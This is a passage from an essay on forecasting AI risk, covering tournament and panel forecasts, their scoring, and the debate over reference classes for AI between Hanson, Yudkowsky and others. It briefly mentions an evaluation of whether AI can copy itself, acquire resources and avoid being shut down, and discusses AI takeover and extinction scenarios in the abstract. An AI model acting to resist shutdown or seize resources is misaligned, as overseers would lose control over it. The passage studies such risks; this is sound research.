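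People who were better at predicting other participants' answers also gave lower risk estimates. In the top fifth of superforecasters by this measure, the median estimate for extinction was 0.088%. In the top fifth of AI experts, which was only five people, it was 0.24%. This could mean the lower figures are more accurate, but superforecasters scored well mainly because they could predict one another's answers, and they are a small community that has spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

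### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

The tournament didn't resolve most of the disagreement, and critics suggested that the participants hadn't spent enough time on AI to understand the other side. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The institute gave 22 people eight weeks for this in April and May 2023. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the study in 2025.

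The organisers chose participants for their disagreement. All eleven sceptics had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and nine of them were superforecasters. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group and tried to summarise that person's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

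The concerned and sceptical groups forecast the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as either extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. By the end, each side could describe the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation for the gap.

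The Forecasting Research Institute traces part of the disagreement to different starting points in history. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from the arrival of more intelligent species, above all humans, which had often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The institute writes that the sceptics were "somewhat anchored" on slow change, but the concerned group could equally be called anchored on past extinctions. The institute also uses the word more loosely than psychologists do, and nobody measured how far the sceptics' forecasts went beyond what a long record of slow change justifies.

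Participants drew on more comparisons than that summary covers, including the Industrial Revolution, growth after earlier inventions, and false alarms such as the year 2000 computer problem. Sceptics also used animal comparisons. One, identified in the study as Blake, pointed out that nobody has ever tried to hunt down every last cockroach, and another, Claire, said that people mostly leave ants alone. The concerned participants were thinking of the large mammals and the other human species. Both groups were asking how a far more capable species treats a weaker one, but they reached opposite answers because they chose different species as examples.

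Much of the remaining disagreement was about speed. Both groups expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when AI would have at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery, while the concerned group gave 40%.

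This fits the idea that the sceptics were relying on a history of slow change, but they also had more specific reasons. They thought AI would need better robots, that companies take years to adopt new tools, and that killing everyone on a large planet is hard. Someone could hold all three views without knowing about electrification.

#### One forecast that moved

During the project, six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited growing attention to AI from politicians and the public. One lowered a forecast from 22.9% to 17.5% after learning more about past extinctions, saying the reference class was "substantially less bleak than I initially thought".

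Rosenberg and colleagues describe that reference class in the main text as the extinction of non-human species after humans arose, but in an appendix as the extinction of other human species because of ours. Freitas-Groff left the second comparison out of his survey because the evidence was too unclear. Either way, the participant's update is the most direct sign in the study that a historical comparison affected somebody's forecast. It looks like learning rather than anchoring, since the participant found out something about the past and moved in the direction the new facts supported.

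The participant's odds fell from about 0.297 to 0.212, a reduction by a factor of 1.4. Reaching the sceptics' final median of 0.12% would have required a factor of about 250. The participant relied on the comparison enough to name it as the reason for the change, but kept most of the original estimate after finding the comparison weaker. This is one person's explanation of one revision, so it can't establish how much history matters in general.

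#### What if growth exploded?

The groups disagreed more about economic growth than about almost anything else. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the probability that, in some year before 2070, world output would exceed its previous record by more than 15%. The median forecast was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the sceptics. The highest forecast from a sceptic, 11.2%, was below the lowest from a concerned participant, 15%.

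When asked to assume that the long record of moderate growth had been broken, only five of the eleven sceptics raised their catastrophe forecasts, while four made no change and two lowered them. If that record were the main reason their forecasts were low, they should have raised them a lot. Of the two sceptics for whom the question mattered most, Ash went from 0.1% to 0.5% and Dean went from 1% to 0.7%.

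The concerned group was just as divided, with five expecting more danger after such growth and six expecting less. Vincent thought an AI useful enough to transform the economy would probably also be capable of destroying the world, and gave a 60% chance of catastrophe if growth exploded and 13.9% if it did not. Stella thought such growth would show that people had learned to control powerful AI, and gave a 1% chance if growth exploded and 19.8% if it did not. Persuading a sceptic that the economic past is a poor guide would therefore not by itself bring them to Vincent's view, because they would still have to decide whether rapid growth makes catastrophe more or less likely.

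Answers to hypothetical questions can be wrong. Concerned participants often said that particular new policies would hardly affect their forecasts, but three lowered theirs during the project because people had begun to take AI risk seriously.

#### Whom people trust

The study also found that sceptics and the concerned group give weight to different experts, which could affect both the comparisons they choose and the forecasts they make. Participants considered 37 possible future developments and said how each would change their estimate. For the median sceptic, the most informative development was superforecasters becoming more worried about AI. The concerned group expected to learn far more from a change of mind among AI safety researchers, from which the median sceptic expected to learn nothing. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated these changes of mind as signs of new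 evidence and didn't plan simply to copy their peers. But people who trust different colleagues will probably also hear different historical examples, along with many other arguments, so the examples they cite can't show whether those examples or the other arguments shaped their forecasts.

A recorded call between Blake and a concerned participant called Wesley shows how hard it is to find the source of a disagreement by talking. Wesley compared the world to a car with a stuck accelerator, whose driver is still steering but has less and less time to react, so the lack of a crash so far is a poor guide to the next mile. Blake replied that forecasting extinction by 2100 is like predicting that the car will crash between two particular markers on a very long road. Wesley then asked whether Blake would be terrified if a far more intelligent alien species landed on Earth. If so, their disagreement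 was about whether AI is like the aliens, and if not, it was about how hard humans are to kill. Blake didn't rule out either possibility, and Wesley was still confused when the call ended.

### A scale made of past technologies

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel brings history into the forecast more directly than the tournament, because the answers to one of its questions include past technologies as examples. In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, the institute asked the panel how likely AI is to reach each level of the Technological Richter Scale by 2040. The examples include credit cards at level 7 (the technology of a decade), electricity at level 8 (a century), agriculture at level 9 (a millennium), and the rise of humans at level 10 (an epoch).

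| Group | Mean level, 2025 | Mean level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The figures for experts and superforecasters come from the 264 people in those groups who answered both times. The gap between the two groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17 in nine months. Most individuals' answers changed little, with 74% staying within one level of their first answer, 15% rising by more than one level and 11% falling by more than one level. The level that people considered most likely changed more visibly. Among superforecasters, the most common choice was the technology of a decade in 2025 and the technology of a century in 2026.

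Very different forecasts can produce the same mean, so the experts' mean of 8.06 doesn't imply that they expect AI to be slightly more important than electricity. Someone who is certain of level 8 has a mean of 8, and so does someone who gives even odds to levels 6 and 10. The levels also have no common unit, so nobody knows whether the step from credit cards to electricity is as large as the step from electricity to agriculture. The full distribution is more useful. Superforecasters in 2026 gave 34% to level 8, 23% to level 9 and 8.5% to level 10, close to the experts' figures.

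The scale itself may well have affected the level of the answers in both years, though it could hardly have caused the rise between 2025 and 2026, since the institute repeated the question. When the institute showed members of the public a list of rare events, several of them picked the lowest number on it. A panellist who isn't sure how to measure a technology's importance might likewise settle on a familiar example near the top of the scale. The labels and examples can also conflict. A respondent who thinks AI will be the most important technology of this century, but less important than electricity was, has no obviously correct level to choose. To find out how much the examples matter, the institute would need a second group who saw the levels without examples or with different ones.

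The panel's forecast for AI matching the impact of agriculture looks high next to its forecast for AGI. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and, if so, a 25% chance that this would happen by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about 20%, yet the experts gave an average of 35% to AI having at least the impact of agriculture by 2040. They may believe that AI can match agriculture without becoming AGI, and a few very high answers can raise an average above the median. But AGI, as the panel defines it, seems easier to reach than an impact as great as farming's. The experts may have found "agriculture" less extreme as one level on a scale than they would have as a separate prediction.

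### Scoring the forecasts

By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares them with the forecasts. On AI, participants had expected too little. These are the probabilities they had given to what AI systems in fact achieved:

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
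|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts were two to four times as close on each question. How much this counts in their favour depends on how far the four results are independent. If they were entirely independent, we could multiply the ratios:

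(21.4/9.3) × (25/7.2) × (43.5/20.1) × (8.6/2.3) ≈ 65

A reader who had trusted the two groups equally on AI progress should then trust the experts 65 times as much. But all four results happened because language models improved faster than people expected. If we treat them as a single surprise, the reader should trust the experts only about 2.5 times as much.

Outside AI, the experts had no such advantage. Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two very simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly.

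The panel, like the tournament, underestimated AI progress. In late 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, so the score meant five correct answers, and that earlier models had already solved three problems between them. The jump was therefore smaller than it looks, but AI still reached the experts' 2030 forecast about five years early.

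In April and May 2026 the panel forecast METR's measure of how long a software task AI can complete, this time at an 80% success rate. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The experts' forecast for the end of 2026 continued the trend reasonably well, but their longer forecast did not. The median expert gave even odds that AI would manage eight-hour tasks by 2030. The number of doublings needed for each step is:

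from 1.5 to 3.4 hours: log₂(3.4/1.5) ≈ 1.2 doublings in about eight months

from 3.4 to 8 hours: log₂(8/3.4) ≈ 1.2 doublings in three to four years

The two medians imply that the doubling time would jump from about seven months to at least two and a half years. The medians may reflect different people's forecasts, and forecasters can have good reasons to expect a slowdown. But superforecasters expected eight-hour tasks in 2028, while continuing the experts' rate for 2026 would have put them in 2027.

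### Being wrong about progress and being wrong about danger

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-run risks. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest, so the tournament data don't support the conclusion that people who underestimated AI's progress have also underestimated its danger.

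The superforecasters' conditional answers help explain why a forecaster can make one of the two kinds of error without the other. When they assumed AGI by 2070, they quadrupled their estimate of the probability of extinction, but only to 1%. A superforecaster who accepts that AI is arriving sooner than expected should probably be more worried than in 2022, but could consistently remain far less worried than the AI experts.

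The catastrophe forecasts will also be hard to score soon. The superforecasters gave AI a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and the experts gave it 0.35%. If 2030 passes without one, the evidence will barely favour the superforecasters, by a ratio of 0.9999/0.9965 ≈ 1.003. Participants in the 2023 collaboration looked for better tests but found only modest ones. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

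### Did history mislead them?

An assumption that all technologies advance slowly could explain the tournament participants' errors about AI, but not their forecasts for climate technology, which were too optimistic. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

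In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. That made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. The AI experts may have understood their subject better, or specialists may tend to be optimistic about the technologies they work on, in which case the AI experts were partly lucky. Four AI results and two climate results are too few to tell which explanation is right.

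A narrower version of the suspicion is more plausible. Several tournament teams cited AI's history of broken promises as a reason to expect slow progress. Over the next three years, the recent trend was a better guide than that history, and the forecasters accused of anchoring on the recent past were closer to the truth. The expert panel made a similar mistake in forecasting eight-hour tasks, following the trend for a few months and then expecting it to slow. In these cases, people gave too little weight to the last few years of measurements and perhaps too much to earlier history.

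But nobody has shown that the teams who cited broken promises made larger errors than the teams who didn't, and those who cited them may have added the history after settling on a number. Some errors may have had nothing to do with history. Several teams mentioned a technical argument about training data, which could have led a forecaster in 2022 to doubt that larger models would keep improving. That forecaster would have been just as surprised by the gold medal.

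## The dispute over whether any reference class fits AI

Some of the tournament teams expected slow progress because earlier predictions of advanced AI had failed. People on every side of the AI debate reason this way, and their argument has three premises:

1. Forecasts from the record of similar past cases are more accurate than forecasts from a detailed story about the case at hand.
2. AI belongs to C, a class of past cases.
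3. In C, the outcome in question happened with frequency f.

On this argument, a forecaster should start near the base rate for the chosen reference class and move away from it only on strong evidence. The teams used past predictions of advanced AI as their reference class, and almost none of those had come true. Someone who fears AI might instead use the arrivals of more capable species, with the share of weaker species that died out as the base rate.

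The argument works only if "similar" keeps the same meaning throughout. If the evidence for relying on past cases comes from tasks that people have done dozens of times, the cases in reference class C must resemble AI about as closely as one such task resembles the next. Most of the dispute is about whether any class resembles AI that closely.

### Three classes for the singularity

In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a 2005 message to a mailing list, Robin Hanson wondered whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine how an innovation will come about and don't check how long similar innovations took. In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), he chose a reference class of four events for the singularity: the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Each led to much faster growth.

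Hanson used this class to predict who would hold power as well as how fast the economy would grow. He thought the pioneers of each new mode of economic growth had gained less over their neighbours than the pioneers of the one before. Britain started the Industrial Revolution, for example, but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe. He attributed this to people becoming better at sharing information and more dependent on one another, so that advantages spread. He therefore expected only moderate inequality from the next transition, and "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world". He also told readers to expect excuses for treating the next transition as an exception, like the ones people had made for internet companies during the dot-com boom.

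Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote for the same blog, answered with a dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain* (2008). It starts from the argument in Plato's *Phaedo* that waking comes from sleep and sleep from waking, so life must likewise come from death, and our souls must survive in between. Yudkowsky's invented sceptic objects that life might resemble a candle, which burns out and doesn't relight the next day. Plato replies that dwelling on differences means taking the inside view, and that if people may argue about reference classes, the manager of every late software project will claim that the project is special. Plato has a point about software managers, but the sceptic also has a point that when people can't agree on what a new thing resembles, it may not resemble anything closely enough to be useful.

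The argument resumed on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality. In *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, a pseudonymous member, taw (2009), discussed scientific warnings of catastrophe, which fit two reference classes, established science and failed doomsday predictions. One reader compared the problem to judging whether a bear is dangerous when most land mammals are harmless but most large predators aren't. Yudkowsky remarked in the same thread that such disputes tend to end in "a game of reference class tennis", which seems to be the origin of the phrase.

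Another reader suggested using only cases that belong to all the reference classes at once. This works in the bear example, because people have met plenty of large predatory land mammals, but not for AI, because nothing so far has been both a new technology and a new intelligent species.

Soon afterwards, taw put belief in the singularity in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and gave that class a success rate of 0%. Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, replied that if he had to play the game, he would choose a third class. Its members were the origin of life and the change from evolution to human design. These are the three classes and the forecasts that go with them:

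| Proposed by | Class | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| taw | Beliefs in the coming of a new world | No singularity |
| Hanson | Animal brains, humans, farming, industry | The whole economy speeds up, and no single AI takes over |
| Yudkowsky | The origin of life, the start of human design | A break so large that anyone who expects continuity will look far too cautious |

Yudkowsky was pointing out that whichever forecast comes true, someone will be able to say afterwards that AI resembled the reference class that matched it and differed from the others. He wasn't recommending his own entry; he preferred to reason about causes, even if that gave only weak and vague predictions.

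He also proposed that a reference class deserves trust only when it contains many past cases, similar forces produced each of them, and the new case differs from the old ones no more than they differ from each other. Hanson's class clearly has too few cases. Different forces arguably produced them as well, since natural selection produced animal brains and people invented farming.

Hanson's class doesn't obviously fail the part of the test about differences, though. An animal brain and a cotton mill have so little in common that AI hardly differs more from the mill than the brain does. Anyone who uses only that part of the test can fit almost anything into a class by choosing members that are already unlike each other. But such a varied class is little help in predicting what the next member will be like.

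Hanson replied in the comments that he had offered many arguments besides this one projection and had never tried to end the discussion. He also thought that inside and outside views differ in degree. Everyone describes the future with abstractions, and the outside view uses ones that stay closer to visible features whose value is widely known. He asked how well people had done in the past with the abstractions Yudkowsky relied on, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving". He had argued in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, that economists often have useful things to say about unprecedented situations.

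This is a fair reply, but Yudkowsky found a weak point in it. Hanson thought it was obvious to compare a future meeting with aliens to past meetings between peoples, many of which ended badly for one side. Yudkowsky asked why he didn't instead extend the trend of such meetings becoming more peaceful as the parties became more advanced. He suggested that Hanson expected AIs to trade with humans for more or less that reason. A forecaster who uses the history of conflict for aliens and the history of trade for AI must be choosing between them based on some belief about aliens and AI, and that belief comes from an inside view.

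### How far the evidence for past cases reaches

Yudkowsky also objected to what the experiments had tested. In one, some people described exactly when, where and how they would do their Christmas shopping, and expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Others gave only a date, on average four days before Christmas. Both groups finished about three days before. In another, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. They said they usually finished one day before, so a forecast based only on past experience would have been almost perfect.

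These are real successes, but nobody has observed a series of singularities. Yudkowsky argued that evidence about homework doesn't justify telling people to stop considering arguments about self-improving AI.

The evidence extends beyond homework to political forecasting. A commenter pointed to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that simple statistical rules generally beat experts on politics and foreign affairs, and that experts committed to one big idea did particularly badly. Political forecasting is a closer comparison with AI than homework is, because it involves complicated causes and clever people with detailed stories. Unlike AI's arrival, though, it provides many similar questions.

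There is much less evidence about forecasts twenty years ahead. One defender of the outside view cited fears that coal would run out in the 1890s and food in the 1960s. Each fear had details to support it, but someone who looked only at other twenty-year periods since 1800 would have correctly predicted that the economy would keep growing. Yudkowsky replied that people who reasoned from a lack of precedent were wrong about nuclear weapons, powered flight and the moon landing. Both men chose their examples knowing how they had turned out, so the exchange shows only that each method has sometimes worked.

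Yudkowsky returned to nuclear physics in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*. A physicist in early 1939 who put the fission chain reaction into a class of amazing new energy sources and gave it a tiny probability would have made a bad and avoidable forecast. Whether a chain reaction was possible depended largely on whether a splitting uranium atom releases enough neutrons to split others, and physicists could measure that within months. When a decisive experiment is that close, the record of earlier energy sources hardly matters. AI forecasters who reason about causes rarely have such an experiment. They can measure how fast current systems improve, but no measurement yet shows whether an AI that improves itself will speed up or run into obstacles.

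### Too many things called the outside view

After reading the research on superforecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo urged forecasters to use the outside view far more, but in 2021 he asked them to stop using the phrase. Someone had told him that any attempt to understand an AGI take-off must rely on the outside view, since nobody has ever seen one. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, because the outside view would need a record of past take-offs to be useful.

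He had noticed people using the phrase for at least seven different things:

- calculating a frequency from similar cases
- extending a trend
- averaging several methods
- correcting for a suspected bias
- deferring to experts or to a large group
- distrusting claims that sound strange
- starting from a low prior, whatever its source

Kahneman and Lovallo meant only the first of these, which Kokotajlo guessed made up about a fifth of the uses he heard. People called Ajeya Cotra's timelines model either an outside view or an inside view, depending on what they were comparing it with.

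Kokotajlo approved of most of these methods when used appropriately, but he worried that people justified each one with experiments on a different method. Someone who says "things usually take longer than people expect" and adds ten years to a timeline has chosen the ten years by intuition, and has probably not looked for biases in the other direction. Calling this the outside view makes it sound as though Kahneman's research supports the ten years. Kokotajlo wanted people to name the method they were using, because a listener who hears "reference class" will naturally ask which one and why.

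The main reply came from a commenter who thought that the items on the list did have something in common, because all or most of them rely on a statistical regularity instead of a causal model of the case. Even distrust of strange claims can be a reference class. If a stranger hands you a flyer which says that politicians are hoarding a quantum cure for cancer, you can reject it without knowing any physics, because you know that strange claims on flyers are nearly always false. The commenter also thought that people reason so badly about the causes of complicated social events that even a rough substitute can be an improvement.

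In the discussion's best example, some people shortened their AI timelines around the late 2010s because computers had roughly matched the computing power of an insect's brain and AI systems seemed about as intelligent as insects. They reasoned that if insect-level computing power and insect-level intelligence had arrived together, human-level AI might arrive soon after computers matched the human brain. But the roboticist Hans Moravec had compared the machines of around 1990 with insects, and in 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that AI had reached insect level in the 1970s. A forecaster who knew about these earlier comparisons would have had good reason to doubt that AI had only just reached insect level, even without finding a specific flaw in the argument. Another commenter objected that Bostrom's remark may have been little more than a joke, which would leave even fewer earlier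 comparisons in the reference class.

The commenter also responded to the problem of reference class tennis by pointing out that any question in a forecasting tournament fits many classes, yet skilled forecasters choose among them and do well. This is good evidence that the choice isn't hopeless. But tournament forecasters find out within months whether they chose well and can adjust, and nobody has had that kind of practice with questions about transformative AI.

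Hanson's own use of the method shows that a short record is weak support for a forecast. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that from an outside view, the AI boom of the time looked no different from earlier ones. It has since gone much further than any of them. One miss doesn't discredit the method, since even well-founded forecasts sometimes fail, but this one rested on only a few earlier booms. Hanson also said that people should usually wait until a problem appears in a substantial form before working on it, so the case for starting early on AI "comes down to arguments that this is an exception". Yudkowsky could accept that description, but he and Hanson disagree about how suspicious we should be of a claimed exception.

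Kokotajlo and his critic came to agree on much, including that anyone judging a forecast should discuss the specific method behind it. Yudkowsky was less hopeful that new vocabulary would help. He predicted that people would keep picking whichever class gave the answer they wanted and calling it reference class forecasting.

### When the outcome picks the class

Even if forecasters agreed on a reference class, they would still have to work out how often its members transformed the economy, and the way they chose those members may already have determined the answer. Hanson's class contains only changes that made growth much faster. It excludes inventions that people expected to transform the economy but that didn't, so the frequency of transformation in the class is 100% by construction.

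The success rate in taw's class is 0% for a similar reason. People think of a belief in a coming new world as a prophecy mostly when the world failed to change. Readers pointed out that farming and industry produced new worlds, and that somebody living through the Industrial Revolution who expected life to change completely would have been right. If such people count, the success rate is above zero.

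Suppose people have expected 50 developments to remake the world, and three of them did (both numbers are invented). A forecaster who counts all 50 gets a frequency of 6%, while one who remembers only the three successes gets 100% and one who remembers only the disappointments gets 0%. To avoid this bias, a forecaster has to define the reference class by what people could have known beforehand and only then look up the outcomes.

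Hanson's class also differs from taw's in that it consists of events rather than predictions, a difference the argument on LessWrong mostly ignored. The record of predictions is mainly evidence about the people who make them. If people who predict a new world are no better than chance, a forecaster who hears such a prediction should keep the probability she had before, which might come from the frequency of events in Hanson's class, rather than lower it to zero. The growth that followed the Industrial Revolution happened even though hardly anyone foresaw it.

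Past transitions are also hard to count. Hanson listed four in June 2008. That November, as his long debate with Yudkowsky began, he wrote that no more than three bursts of mutually improving tools had greatly changed growth in human history. The two figures are consistent because one of the four transitions, animal brains, came before humans. But a reader of Yudkowsky's *the weak inside view*, a post from the same month, thought there had been many more than four, starting with multicellular life, and that the internet might be the latest. Another reader, commenting on the earlier dialogue, compared Hanson's method to predicting the next Miss World's shoe size from the sizes of the last four winners.

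Small numbers also undermine the advice to leave f only on strong evidence. Suppose that an outcome has never happened in a class, and that a forecaster uses the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior from Freitas-Groff's calculations. The starting odds in favour of the outcome are then 0.5 to n + 0.5, where n is the number of cases:

with 4 cases: 0.5 to 4.5, or 1 to 9

with 400 cases: 0.5 to 400.5, or 1 to 801

To reach even odds, the forecaster needs evidence about 800 times as likely if the outcome is coming as if it isn't when she starts from the larger class, but only nine times as likely when she starts from the smaller one. The conclusion can therefore be too strong even if all the premises are true. A handful of loosely similar cases gives a forecaster a starting estimate, but quite ordinary evidence about AI itself should be enough to change it.

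### The same complaint about frightening comparisons

So far, those using history have mostly been sceptics, and their critics have mostly expected AI to be dangerous. In 2024 Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, directed the same criticism at people who fear AI, who often say that AIs could be like aliens or could treat people as people treat animals. They also compare training AI with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans use contraception. They argue that an AI might similarly end up wanting something other than what its developers trained it to want.

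Barnett objected that such comparisons show little more than that a bad outcome is logically possible, but leave listeners feeling that they have a model of how AI will behave. He thought AI differed greatly from the cases it was compared to. Aliens would arrive from elsewhere, and wild animals played no part in designing humans, whereas developers train AIs on human writing, inspect them, and keep the ones that people like to work with. He wanted people who worry about AI to explain in detail how it would go wrong. Yudkowsky, who is among the people most worried about AI, had demanded something similar from Hanson.

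*Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* similarly criticizes the comparison between AI and biological threats, which has directly inspired policies. It compares the features of the two and concludes that the differences are more compelling than the similarities.

One answer to such complaints is that nobody can avoid comparisons. Even saying that AI runs on computer chips reminds listeners of other things that run on chips, and some of those associations will mislead them. This is true, but it is a reason to choose comparisons carefully, which both Barnett and the critic of biorisk could accept.

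Many comparisons aren't meant as forecasts. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* describes two modest uses. An analogy can prove that something can have a given property. For example, someone who doubts that any technology could do more harm than good might reconsider after thinking about cigarettes. An analogy can also show where a category's boundaries lie. Research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them can show someone new to the term what "dual-use" technology is, namely technology that can both help and harm.

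One case is enough when a comparison is used this way. The mammoth example rebuts the claim that a more capable species would never wipe out others unintentionally, but not the view that this is possible but unlikely. A defender of the biorisk comparison suggested a similarly modest use for it, which was to show that governments might neglect a danger even after a warning, as they have neglected pandemics. The critic replied that ideal reasoners could accept that point without accepting the rest of the comparison, but that real audiences don't. The experiments on "Blitzkrieg" and boxcars give this worry some support, because the students acted on resemblances they didn't report noticing.

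Another reader replied to Barnett that people who want probabilities should use reference classes, which are more systematic than single analogies and leave less room for cherry-picking. The same reader admitted that people still have to choose and weigh the classes, and can be just as biased when they do. Barnett's objections to single analogies also apply to reference classes. If AI differs from an invading species because people design it, it differs from a whole class of invading species for the same reason.

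### Which class a confident forecast needs

Freitas-Groff argues that reference classes are useful even if forecasters can't find the right one. When a forecaster lists many classes with their frequencies, readers can see which classes a confident conclusion relies on. For example, a forecaster who is nearly certain of doom must rely either on the loss of large animals after humans arrived or on a reason that doesn't come from history.

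The same exercise is just as awkward for the other side. Suppose that a sceptic is 80% sure that the singularity belongs with failed prophecies, would give it no chance at all in that case, and would otherwise give it a 30% chance this century. The sceptic's overall estimate should be

0.8 × 0% + 0.2 × 30% = 6%

To get below 1% while keeping the other numbers, the sceptic would have to be about 97% sure of having chosen the right reference class. It's hard to see what could justify that much confidence when intelligent people choose such different classes.

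Listing reference classes doesn't help against someone like Yudkowsky, whose confidence comes from a causal argument. But it does show that his confidence doesn't come from history, so an opponent can stop offering rival historical episodes and examine the causal argument. Barnett replies this way with his points about how developers train and select AI systems.

Hanson's warning about exceptions still applies. People who say that their own project is different are usually wrong, and someone with an elaborate theory of AI may have trouble noticing if she is making the same mistake. She should at least say in advance what makes AI different and what she would expect to see if it weren't. The critics are also right that no reference class available for AI has earned as much trust as students' past essays, and that calling a comparison "the outside view" doesn't justify dismissing an argument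 without considering it.

In the 2009 thread, taw claimed that even a fairly bad reference class is far more reliable than the best inside view anyone can realistically expect. He also doubted that Yudkowsky's weak causal predictions were much better than chance. Hanson was sceptical of those predictions too, but said he would defer to systematic data. He proposed collecting past controversies, recording what each style of reasoning would have implied at the time, and checking which had been right.

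## Methods that reduce dependence on a single comparison

A small test similar to the one Hanson proposed already existed. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) asked experts to predict how eight real conflicts had ended, either by unaided judgment or by systematically using similar past conflicts. Green and Armstrong suspected that people who reason from history stop looking once they find one case that supports their forecast. For example, when the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, officials relied on a comparison with the port of Milford Haven in Wales, which had not operated long enough to prove safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground at Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

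In this procedure, an administrator writes a short, neutral description of the conflict and lists possible outcomes. Each expert names as many similar cases as possible, rates each one's similarity from 0 to 10, and matches its result to an outcome on the list. The administrator then uses the outcome of the highest-rated case as the forecast, a rule chosen in advance. For a hostile bid for a telephone company, one expert named a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The bank's buyer had paid roughly its original offer, so the administrator forecast that the telephone company's buyer would too.

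The other conflicts included a nurses' pay dispute and two countries close to war over a dam. The researchers disguised them and threw out answers from experts who recognised one. Green and Armstrong's 2004 working paper gives the detailed results:

| Source of the forecast | Correct |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Unaided judgment | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts who could name a case | 46% |
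| Experts who named one case | 38% |
| Experts who named two or more | 56% |
| Experts who named two or more and had direct experience of the closest | 60% |

The 60% comes from only 23 forecasts, so its standard error is about ten percentage points. The researchers also didn't assign experts to the two methods at random, and they counted experts who couldn't think of a similar case as unaided. Experts who can name several cases may be better forecasters to begin with, which could explain some of the improvement.

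The greater accuracy of experts who named several cases doesn't seem to come from combining them. The fixed rule for turning cases into forecasts used only the closest case, however many an expert had named, and when Green and Armstrong tried four ways of pooling all 210 cases, accuracy fell to 39% or 40%. Perhaps people who search longer find a better match. The fixed rule did help where experts contradicted the outcome of their own cases. In those 22 forecasts, the experts were right 25% of the time, while the rule would have been right 45% of the time.

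*Relative performance of methods for forecasting special events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2015) later found a smaller benefit in a test on events such as conflicts and epidemics. Structured analogies improved accuracy by an average of 8.4% over unaided judgment, while groups that discussed the question improved it by 40.6%. In Green and Armstrong's study, collaboration hadn't helped.

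The method probably would not work as well for AI. A mediator may have sat through a dozen strikes, but nobody has direct experience of the electrification of factories or the arrival of humans in Australia. The experts also chose from a list of three to six possible outcomes, one of which had already happened, and no such list exists for AI in 2040. The rule can also create the dependence on one episode that the method was supposed to reduce. A forecaster who rated electricity 7 and the atomic bomb 6 would get a forecast based entirely on electricity.

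### Weighting many cases by similarity

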